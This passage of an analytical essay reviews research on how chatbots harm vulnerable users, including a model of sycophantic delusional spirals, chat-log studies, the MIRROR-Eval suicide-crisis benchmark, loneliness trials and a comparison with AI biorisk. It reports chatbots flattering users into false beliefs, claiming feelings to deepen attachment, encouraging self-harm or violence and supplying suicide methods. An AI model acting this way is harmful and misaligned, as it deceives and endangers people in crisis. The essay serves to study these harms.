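4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Each piece of evidence for the false statement multiplies her odds on it by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5, and each piece against it divides them by 1.5. If she has heard *n* more pieces for the statement than against it, her odds are

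$$\frac{P(\text{false statement})}{P(\text{truth})} = 1.5^{\,n}$$

Twelve extra pieces of evidence for the false statement bring the odds in its favor to about 130 to 1, or more than 99 percent certainty. This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot, because most of the evidence it gives is against the false statement. A sycophantic chatbot gives evidence for whatever the user says, so if she leans slightly toward the false statement, she voices it more often, hears more in its favor and becomes more convinced.

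The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became 99 percent sure of the false statement. Even when one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users became that sure than with an impartial chatbot. For comparison, the researchers cite a measured sycophancy rate of 50 to 70 percent in leading models.

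In the model, fewer users spiraled when the chatbot could not invent evidence, but some still did because it could choose which true evidence to mention. The chance that at least one of two true pieces of evidence points the wrong way is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 percent. A chatbot that never lies can therefore support a false belief in 64 percent of rounds, while an impartial chatbot would mention misleading evidence in only 40 percent. Warning users that the chatbot might be flattering them also helped but did not solve the problem.

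The user in this model is perfectly rational and hears only from the chatbot. The result shows that flattery can be enough to produce a delusion, but it is not an estimate of how often real people develop one.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and used a language model to label them. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5 percent attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The researchers kept only logs that contained signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much more flattery these people received than other users.

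Even mild agreement from a chatbot can do harm. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the highest risk where ordinarily supportive behavior reinforced the user's particular illness. Validation comforts most people who are upset, but it can confirm a depressed person's belief that they are worthless. Most people with a new plan enjoy enthusiasm, but it can encourage a manic person who may already be overconfident and sleeping too little. The harm is hard to spot in any one reply because the same words would be kind to someone else.

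### Long conversations, attachment and isolation

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After a chatbot has agreed with someone for fifty messages, its next reply is therefore based on a long record of agreement, which is probably one reason safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. Most automated tests check a single reply to a single message, so they would miss this weakening.

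In the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, concerning chatbot behavior rose from turn to turn, most steeply when the simulated user was manic or psychotic. Some conversations stayed safe, some deteriorated slowly, some went wrong almost at once, and some recovered. They lasted at most ten turns, whereas the conversations in the lawsuits went on for months. The researchers also told the simulated user to plan messages likely to draw out a failure, so part of the rise must come from the user pushing harder and harder. Real users in a crisis may also push, though without planning to.

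Long conversations also give people time to become attached. People have credited chatbots with understanding since ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, and researchers call this the ELIZA effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent language strengthens the impression of a mind, and that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. An "this is an AI" label may therefore do little for users who already know they are talking to one.

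Chatbots often encourage users' attachment to them. In 18 of the 19 logs Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot implied that it had feelings or was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn it romantic.

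Attachment to a chatbot can then displace contact with other people. A chatbot will discuss the same subject at any hour and for as long as the user wants, so a lonely user starts going to it first. Friends hear less from the user, so fewer people can notice a crisis or say that an idea sounds wrong. This makes sycophancy more dangerous, because the user's situation becomes more like that of the user in the mathematical model, who hears only from the chatbot.

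The steps are plausible, but the evidence that chatbots cause isolation is weak. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) cites research linking heavy use of companion apps to lower well-being among people with few social contacts. But unhappy people with few friends may also be the most likely to download a companion app.

### Characters, dangerous information and MIRROR-Eval

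Companion apps add a danger of their own because their models are designed to answer in the voice of a character that a company or user describes. This is harmless most of the time. But when a user says they want to die, a safe reply usually has to break the scene, ask directly about suicide and point the user to people who can help. A character written as a bully or a jealous lover has no reason within the story to do these things.

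Whether information is dangerous can depend on who reads it. Facts that a nurse or a worried parent could use safely may help a suicidal person carry out a plan, as Adam Raine's parents allege happened with their son.

*MIRROR-Eval* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*) tests both problems on products people use. Most of the researchers are from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, and one is from the nonprofit FAR.AI. They had a language model play six people: a 13-year-old girl, a 17-year-old boy, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Each appeared at two stages of a suicidal crisis, either thinking about suicide without a plan or explicitly planning it.

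The simulated users talked to eight product configurations: four general chatbots, the companion app Replika, and three Character.AI characters called Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader. Ten conversations for each combination made 8 × 6 × 2 × 10 = 960 conversations, each 20 turns long.

Another model, GPT-5.4, then judged every reply against a rubric of nine harmful behaviors and seven protective ones. The harmful behaviors include shaming the user, affirming hopeless beliefs, presenting suicide as peaceful and giving information about suicide methods. The main measure is the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behavior. One reply can contain several instances, so a conversation can reach five with fewer than five bad replies.

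| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The Therapist did worse than the Bully. In one conversation, it responded with contempt when a middle-aged man first mentioned suicidal thoughts, and it mocked his drinking. Warm replies could be just as bad. When the widow said she was about to end her life, Replika in effect wished her a good night. Even with the best product, Claude Sonnet 5, 46.7 percent of conversations contained at least one harmful behavior.

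Recognizing the crisis did not ensure a safe reply. Grok recognized the risk in 85 percent of its conversations, yet it produced five or more harmful behaviors in nearly as many. Across the four general chatbots, better recognition was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies (a correlation of −0.165). Similarly, OpenAI's moderation system allegedly flagged hundreds of Raine's messages without stopping a conversation.

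Companion apps also got worse when the user began to plan suicide. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 harmful behaviors per conversation, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. The companion apps gave almost no information about methods at the earlier stage but began giving it at the planning stage, usually in conversations where they also made suicide sound peaceful or normal.

The reliability of these numbers depends largely on the judge, GPT-5.4. Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions but did not check the judge's verdicts. Two of the six rejected the definition of "substituting professional care", which Liao and colleagues then revised along with the rest of the rubric. That behavior makes up about 30 percent of the companion apps' total at the planning stage. Some verdicts also look harsh. For example, the judge marked down a reply in which Grok gave crisis line numbers and told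 a girl that she was allowed to wish she could vanish. Under the rubric, empathy alone should not count as affirming a harmful belief, and clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether this reply was only empathetic or affirmed such a belief.

The judge is also an OpenAI model and could favor GPT-5.5, although Claude Sonnet 5 scored even better. The users were simulated, and their language and circumstances reflected Singapore, so results may differ elsewhere. The companies have probably changed their products since the tests in mid-2026. None of this seems likely to erase a gap as large as 10 versus 92.5 percent, but I would put little weight on the ranking of products only a few points apart.

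Chatbots also seem to reply inconsistently in real conversations, not just simulated ones. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which their participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. Most of those conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model.

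### Acute harm and slow harm

Acute harm is a crisis such as a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode. MIRROR-Eval measures how products behave in such a crisis. Slow harm, such as dependence or withdrawal from other people, builds over months. It can lead to acute harm, for example when a user who has drifted away from friends has nobody to call on a bad night.

The two kinds of harm call for different ways of reading a conversation. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed parents and specialists in child development excerpts from young people's real conversations on Character.AI. Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk as soon as suicide or flirtation came up. The specialists looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or lasting dependence. Both approaches make sense, because one sentence can reveal an emergency,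 while slow harm may consist entirely of replies that nobody would object to individually.

Slow harm is difficult to test for. Ben-Zion and colleagues warn that overattachment and isolation may develop over weeks or months before any overt harm, but their benchmark consists of single exchanges. It can therefore detect a reply that invites dependence, but not whether anyone became dependent.

Slow harm is also hard to detect. The Hemingway Report, a newsletter about mental health, describes a hypothetical man called Marcus who has talked to an AI companion for five months because it is easier than texting his busy friends. He doesn't think of himself as lonely. He may be losing the habit of friendship, or he may be better off because he would otherwise have spent those evenings alone. Nobody can tell without knowing how he would have lived without the companion.

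Newspapers will not report any slow harm to Marcus because, unlike a suicide, it has no date or obvious victim. Companies will therefore have little commercial reason to prevent such harm, even if it turns out to be large.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a competent adult asks how to climb a mountain alone in winter, gets an accurate answer that includes the risks, and is badly injured. This is not vulnerable-user harm, because he was no more exposed than most people who might attempt the climb. The same injury would count if he had been in a manic episode and had set out that night without sleeping. The chatbot may have received the same question in both cases. What counts as vulnerable-user harm depends on facts about the user that the chatbot will often lack.

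A request framed as fiction raises the same difficulty. A user who asks about suicide for a novel may come to no harm if she really is writing one, but if she is in crisis, the framing does not protect her, and any resulting injury is vulnerable-user harm. The MIRROR-Eval rubric counts information about methods as harmful even inside fiction. That is reasonable in a test where every simulated user is suicidal, but such a test cannot show how the rule would affect real novelists. Even researchers with the transcripts in front of them find it difficult to tell the two kinds of request apart. Moore and colleagues went through many rounds of revision to get their labeling model to distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

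The definition fits less well when a deluded user attacks someone else. One man in the study by Moore and colleagues believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to. Across 82 messages that expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3 percent and 17 percent.

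If a chatbot reinforced a user's delusion and he hurt someone because of it, the damage to his own mind and life would be vulnerable-user harm, but the victim's injury would not, because the victim was not using the chatbot. The injury does not fit uplift harm well either, because the chatbot would have strengthened his reasons for attacking without making him more capable of it. Article 5 of the AI Act avoids this gap by counting harm to "another person". Extending the definition of vulnerable-user harm in the same way seems sensible, since the user's delusion would still have led to the injury.

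Bad medical advice to a healthy user should not count as harm to a vulnerable user. A chatbot might wrongly tell a healthy adult to ignore new chest pain, and she might die because she put off seeing a doctor. The Hemingway Report calls this clinical harm and separates it from crises and slow psychological change. She was not especially vulnerable, since most adults would have been just as easily misled. Her death is not uplift harm, because nobody malicious was involved, and it is too serious to call reputational harm. It results from an ordinary product error, and none of the three categories covers it.

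## How large the harm is and how it compares with uplift harm

Estimates of vulnerable-user harm usually start from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which gives estimated percentages of users who show signs of serious trouble in their ChatGPT conversations in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages convert into people as follows.

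| Sign in a user's conversations that week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the psychosis and mania group at about 490,000 because it applies the same percentage to a smaller number of users. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

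The weekly figure also doesn't establish the yearly total. It could range from 1.2 million people, if the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week.

Rare conditions are hard to count because even a detection system that catches most real cases will raise some false alarms, and these can make up a large share of the users it flags. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches 4 of them but wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995. It then flags 7 in 10,000, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent, but 3 of those 7 users have no such signs and the system has missed one user who does.

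Even a perfect count would measure distress among users, not harm done by the chatbot. People bring ChatGPT suicidal thoughts that began elsewhere, and the count would be the same if every one of them left the conversation safer. Estimating the harm would also require knowing how often ChatGPT answers these people badly and how much a bad answer changes what they do.

OpenAI has partly answered the first question. It estimates that its updates cut substandard replies about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject, the new model met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. Applying the 9 percent failure rate to 1.2 million people would greatly overstate the number of bad conversations, at 108,000 a week, because OpenAI chose test cases that models tend to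 fail. What counts as a bad reply is also debatable, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI's figures don't help answer the second question, because they cover conversations and not what people did afterward.

### A baseline for suicide

Since nobody can count the harm directly, it helps to work out how many deaths an effect of a given size would cause. The World Health Organization's latest estimate, in WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, is that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. Suppose that a tenth of the world uses a chatbot and that these users die by suicide at the average rate. About 72,700 of them will then die this way each year even if chatbots have no effect at all. If chatbot use changes their risk by a fraction *e*, the change in yearly deaths is

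$$\Delta D = 72{,}700 \times e$$

A 1 percent rise in risk would mean about 727 more deaths a year, and a 1 percent fall would mean 727 fewer.

ChatGPT has roughly 800 million users, a tenth of the world's population, so at the baseline rate about 1,400 of them would die by suicide in an average week. WHO reports indications of more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide, which would mean at least 28,000 attempts a week. The 1.2 million people OpenAI counts are about 40 times that number, so most of them probably do not attempt suicide that week.

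The assumption that users die by suicide at the world's average rate is probably wrong. In 2021, 73 percent of suicides occurred in low- and middle-income countries, and chatbot users may be distributed differently. The world rate is also partly modeled, because 97 countries with about 61 percent of all suicides lack death records good enough to use directly. Where suicidal behavior is illegal or considered shameful, officials may record a suicide as an accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites research suggesting that people with existing vulnerabilities use AI more heavily. If so, the suicide rate among heavy users may be well above average even without any effect from the chatbot.

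A single percentage also hides opposite effects on different people. A net rise of 727 deaths could mean that chatbots contributed to 727 deaths and prevented none, or that they contributed to 3,727 and prevented 3,000. In the second case, shutting the chatbots down would save a net 727 lives, while fixing their failures and keeping the benefits could save 3,727.

No trial could measure an effect this small. For a yearly death rate *p* and a relative change *e*, the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

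$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{p\,e^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the usual ones for a 5 percent false-positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With *p* at 9 in 100,000 and *e* at 1 percent, each group would need about 1.7 billion people for a year. Detecting even a 20 percent change would require more than four million people in each group. Researchers therefore measure outcomes that vary in everyone, such as loneliness or scores on a depression questionnaire. They have no reliable way to convert a change in those scores into a number of deaths.

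### What the trials have found

These studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores typically differ from the average. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

Taking chatbots away from ordinary users seems to make them slightly less lonely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and enforced this with software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a further survey. Emotional state and general well-being did not change detectably.

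About 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so few were replacing friends with a companion. Some said they took their questions to colleagues or family when they didn't have it, which suggests ChatGPT had been replacing small everyday contacts. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Everyone in the study had also been willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week. People who depend heavily on a chatbot would be less likely to accept that offer, so Zhao and colleagues may have missed the users for whom stopping matters most.

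In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of how a chatbot's manner affects people. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to intensely friendly. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to either discuss emotional and personal topics or debate UK policy.

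After a month, the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimate was 0.00 SD, plus or minus 0.05, which rules out all but a tiny average effect. People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. They may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed, because they did about as well as a separate sample who had talked to the AI only once. That comparison is weaker than the others because Kirk and colleagues did not assign people at random between the month-long and single-conversation studies.

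The friendlier versions produced more attachment, even as they became less enjoyable. At the first session, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. People who talked to the friendlier versions were also sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship. Overall, 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues calculate that friendly versions produced one additional person with this pattern for every 23 exposed, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The pattern could be an early stage of slow harm, though it is not a clinical diagnosis. The moderately friendly setting produced the most attachment, and models released in 2025 were fairly close to it.

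The evidence on companion apps over longer periods is less reliable. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, which was mostly associated with spending less time with other people. The indirect associations through reduced contact were tiny, at about 0.02 SD. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out, and they may differ from those who responded again. The study also measured social contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so its data cannot show which changed first.

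*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a shorter experiment, a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

Trials of chatbots as treatment give more encouraging results. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks, and analyzed 147 of them. Compared with no intervention, the therapy app reduced scores on a standard depression questionnaire by 0.47 SD and ChatGPT reduced them by 0.44 SD. Scores on a second depression scale and on measures of anxiety and well-being did not change significantly.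 The control group knew it was getting nothing, which tends to make any intervention look better, and only 39 percent of the therapy-app group finished all their sessions.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots delivered cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and correct distorted thoughts. They reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations on average, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.62, but had no clear effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots chose their replies from prepared responses, so they could not make up a reply that endorsed a user's delusion. The result is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT or Character.AI, which generate their replies.

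An AI tool that encourages people to connect with each other may also help with loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial with students at several institutions, in which one group had a tool that encouraged them to take steps such as thanking someone. Loneliness fell over a semester in both groups, but faster in the group with the tool. The tool did not reduce depression, anxiety or anger.

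These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compare chatbots with different things. A few weeks of structured conversation about one's problems may well be better than nothing for mild depression, and an assistant that answers every question may still leave a person slightly lonelier than asking colleagues would. *CoMPASS* (2026) summarizes a similar split among studies of companionship, where some link companion use to more loneliness and others find relief comparable to that from human contact.

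### What the averages miss

The people most at risk are largely missing from these trials. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, as a safety precaution. Kirk and colleagues studied the general adult population and monitored participants' welfare throughout. All ten trials in the review by Yuan and colleagues enrolled adults, so they provide little evidence about the effect on a 14-year-old.

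Small trials also can't detect rare disasters. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents in their trial, in which 104 participants used a chatbot. As a rule of thumb for 95 percent confidence, an event that does not occur among *n* people could still have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. Here that is nearly 3 percent, or more than 20 million people if it applied to all of ChatGPT's weekly users.

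The ChatGPT group in that trial mostly used GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine's parents say was defective. The trial's result and the parents' claim could both be correct, because the same agreeable manner could slightly lift the mood of most users over three weeks and still endanger a few people over several months.

Doctors have described individual cases of psychosis and suicide in people who were using chatbots. These reports can establish the order of events and suggest a mechanism, but they have no comparison group and cannot show how common the problem is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concludes that systematic studies are lacking and that there is "no clear evidence" that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition. This conclusion is not reassuring, because it reflects how little research exists.

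Health records could help if researchers could link them to chatbot use. The researchers would still have to separate illness that chatbots worsened from illness that led people to use chatbots more. Following the same people before and after they start using a chatbot would be better than comparing users with non-users at one point in time, although someone may start because their condition is getting worse.

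### Visible deaths and averted deaths

People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide do not show up in lawsuits, and they are hard to count by other methods too. Even someone who credits a chatbot with saving their life is guessing at what they would otherwise have done. Averted deaths therefore appear only as a lower death rate across a large group, and a 1 percent difference is hard to detect when many other things change suicide rates from year to year.

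The deaths that become public are also hard to interpret. On the assumptions above, about 1,400 chatbot users would die by suicide every week even if chatbots had no effect on the risk. Some of them would have written to a chatbot about suicide, because people in crisis often confide in whoever or whatever is available, and their families would find disturbing transcripts. If chatbots raised the risk by 1 percent, 727 of roughly 73,400 yearly deaths would be additional, and nobody could say with confidence which ones. The 33 suits in the California proceeding are therefore compatible with either an increase or a decrease of 727 deaths a year worldwide.

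### Comparison with biological attacks

Uplift harm has no comparable baseline. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has occurred, so the warnings rest on limited evidence. Researchers have had to ask people for their best guesses.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, although most participants had not expected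 AI to reach that level until after 2030.

AI therefore adds 1.2 percentage points to the risk. Multiplied by the survey's minimum death toll, this gives

$$(0.015 - 0.003) \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}200$$

expected deaths a year. A 1.7 percent rise in suicide among chatbot users would cause about as many. Judged by these figures alone, the two harms are of similar size, and a modest change in the assumed effect on suicide would reverse their order.

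But 100,000 deaths is the smallest toll that counts, and an epidemic could kill far more. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model starts with the number of people who could make a dangerous virus and narrows it to those who would try and not be stopped. It then factors in the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of people an epidemic would kill, for which the central estimate is 2.5 million. Righetti estimates that if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no new precautions, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median of 8,000. If AI also helped to discover new viruses, Righetti puts the figure at 50,000.

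Other evidence lowers the estimate. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks related to making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 percent of those with access to mid-2025 AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. After learning this, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised novices' success fivefold, they put it at 0.7 percent.

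For each estimate of how much AI adds to biological risk, the table gives the increase in chatbot users' suicide risk that would cause the same number of deaths.

| Estimate of biological risk | Expected deaths a year added by AI | Equivalent rise in users' suicide risk |
|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues, fivefold help to novices, minimum toll | 400 | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, minimum toll | 1,200 | 1.7% |
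| Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 | 8% |
| Righetti, laboratory and planning help | 12,000 | 17% |
| Righetti, with new viruses as well | 48,000 | 66% |

The first row probably overstates the deaths somewhat, because that survey also counted outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars without killing 100,000 people. It also included accidental releases, which are not uplift harm.

The figures in the lower rows may be too small. Righetti's 14,000 is the middle of a range from 1,200 to 305,000, but expected harm depends on the average, which a few very large values can raise far above the middle. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that vary this widely, the average is roughly four times the middle value, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. Most of that comes from scenarios Righetti considers unlikely. Someone who distrusts forecasts of such extremes will therefore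 rank the two harms very differently from someone who accepts them, even if they agree about the more probable scenarios.

In a newer survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe of this kind a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the expected deaths over the whole period are 640,000 and 8 million respectively. Even the lower figure exceeds the 72,700 suicides a year among chatbot users in the baseline.

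However, that survey covers every route from AI to disaster, including accidents and military systems, so only an unknown part of the total is uplift harm. For smaller disasters, panel members most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, and they ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. People are also poor at judging very small probabilities. An expert who wrote 0.08 percent might as easily have written 0.02 percent, which would cut the estimate of expected deaths by three-quarters.

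The ranking also depends on which models one counts. If the mid-2025 models in the Active Site trial gave novices no real help, their uplift harm by this route was close to zero, and any increase in suicide would have outweighed it. Those models are now well behind the best, such as Fable 5, and future models will presumably offer more help still. It is less clear whether progress will raise or lower the number of suicides, because chatbots may reply more safely while more people confide in them.

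Safeguards also complicate the comparison. The estimate of 1,200 deaths comes from a question about what AI can do, whereas any present effect on suicide occurs with today's safeguards in place. The first survey also asked experts to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. At the minimum death toll, these protections would reduce AI's contribution from 950 expected deaths a year to 100. A comparison can therefore overstate uplift harm almost tenfold if it leaves out protections that governments and companies might put in place.

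For anyone who accepts Righetti's central estimate, the small chance of a catastrophe makes uplift the larger expected harm. Vulnerable-user harm could match it only if chatbots raised their users' suicide risk by about 17 percent, and no trial has yet shown that they raise it at all. Researchers should be able to detect an increase of that size in countries with good death records if they could compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, but they might never be able to detect a 1 percent increase.

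The comparison counts only deaths, so it leaves out most of what vulnerable users might suffer, including suicide attempts, psychotic episodes and months of withdrawal from friends. It also leaves out cyberattacks and other forms of uplift. But even a 1 percent increase in suicide would kill more people each year than a Boeing 747 can carry, so anyone claiming that headline harms do little damage needs evidence that chatbots have almost no harmful effect on suicide, which the trials so far cannot provide.

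## How press coverage, lawsuits and laws have changed what companies do

Newspapers give accidents and homicides far more coverage than disease, relative to the number of people each kills. Combs and Slovic's *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979) counted the deaths reported in two local American papers, in Oregon and Massachusetts. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. They also ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Members of the public made similar errors when they guessed how common each cause was, but the study couldn't show whether newspaper coverage caused the errors.

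### Why a chatbot-linked death becomes news

Most suicides get no national coverage, partly because guidelines for journalists advise restraint. When a family sues a chatbot company, reporters have a named victim (often a teenager), parents willing to talk, and a product many of their readers use.

Written transcripts may be the most important factor in press coverage of these lawsuits. Families usually have to reconstruct from memory what someone in crisis heard from a friend or read on a website, but ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine are in writing, and his parents quote them at length in their complaint. US law generally protects newspapers that accurately report the allegations in a court filing, so reporters can print such quotations before anyone has proved the case.

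Psychologists have found that people will sometimes do more for one specific person than for a large anonymous group, a tendency called the identifiable-victim effect. In the best-known experiment, from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38 to charity, while people who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, perhaps because the statistics dampened their sympathy for her.

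The effect may be much weaker than that experiment suggests. Lee and Feeley's review, *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), found an average correlation of only 0.05. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the experiment with hypothetical donations and found no difference. So readers' sympathy for named victims may explain only a little of the coverage. Reporters need a person and an event to have a story, no matter how readers would respond to a statistic.

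Slow harm is hard to report on, partly because a family has no reason to search a man's phone just because he is seeing less of his friends. A reporter would have to rely on surveys, and the effects in the survey of Character.AI users were too small to make a headline.

The litigation began with the deaths of two boys, aged 14 and 16. Much of what companies and legislators have done since applies only to minors.

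### What the companies changed

OpenAI responded to the Raines' suit the day they filed it, August 26, 2025, with a post titled "Helping people when they need it most". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the company listed safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It also conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

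A week later, OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reports that the company was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently. It also promised to soon let parents link their accounts to their teenagers', and launched those controls at the end of September.

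OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (October 2025) describes controls that let parents switch off ChatGPT's memory, set hours when it is unavailable and receive an alert if the company detects possible signs of serious self-harm. But the teenager has to agree to link the accounts, and one who is hiding his conversations from his family, as the Raines say Adam was, has a reason to refuse.

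In January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction, which does not depend on the teenager's consent. It estimates from account activity whether a user is under 18, and OpenAI gives the more restricted version to anyone whose age is uncertain. The September plan also included trusted contacts, people whom users can name in advance for ChatGPT to involve in a crisis, but these came later than the parental controls.

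Character.AI moved more slowly but eventually went further. Garcia sued in October 2024, and the company introduced parental controls in March 2025. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25 but could still use them in other ways, such as making stories. A day earlier, senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

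On August 14, 2025, Reuters published extracts from leaked internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. In response, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. It then said it would train its chatbots to avoid romance, suicide and eating disorders in conversations with teenagers. Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry* notes that by early September both Meta and OpenAI had announced limits on conversations about suicide. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

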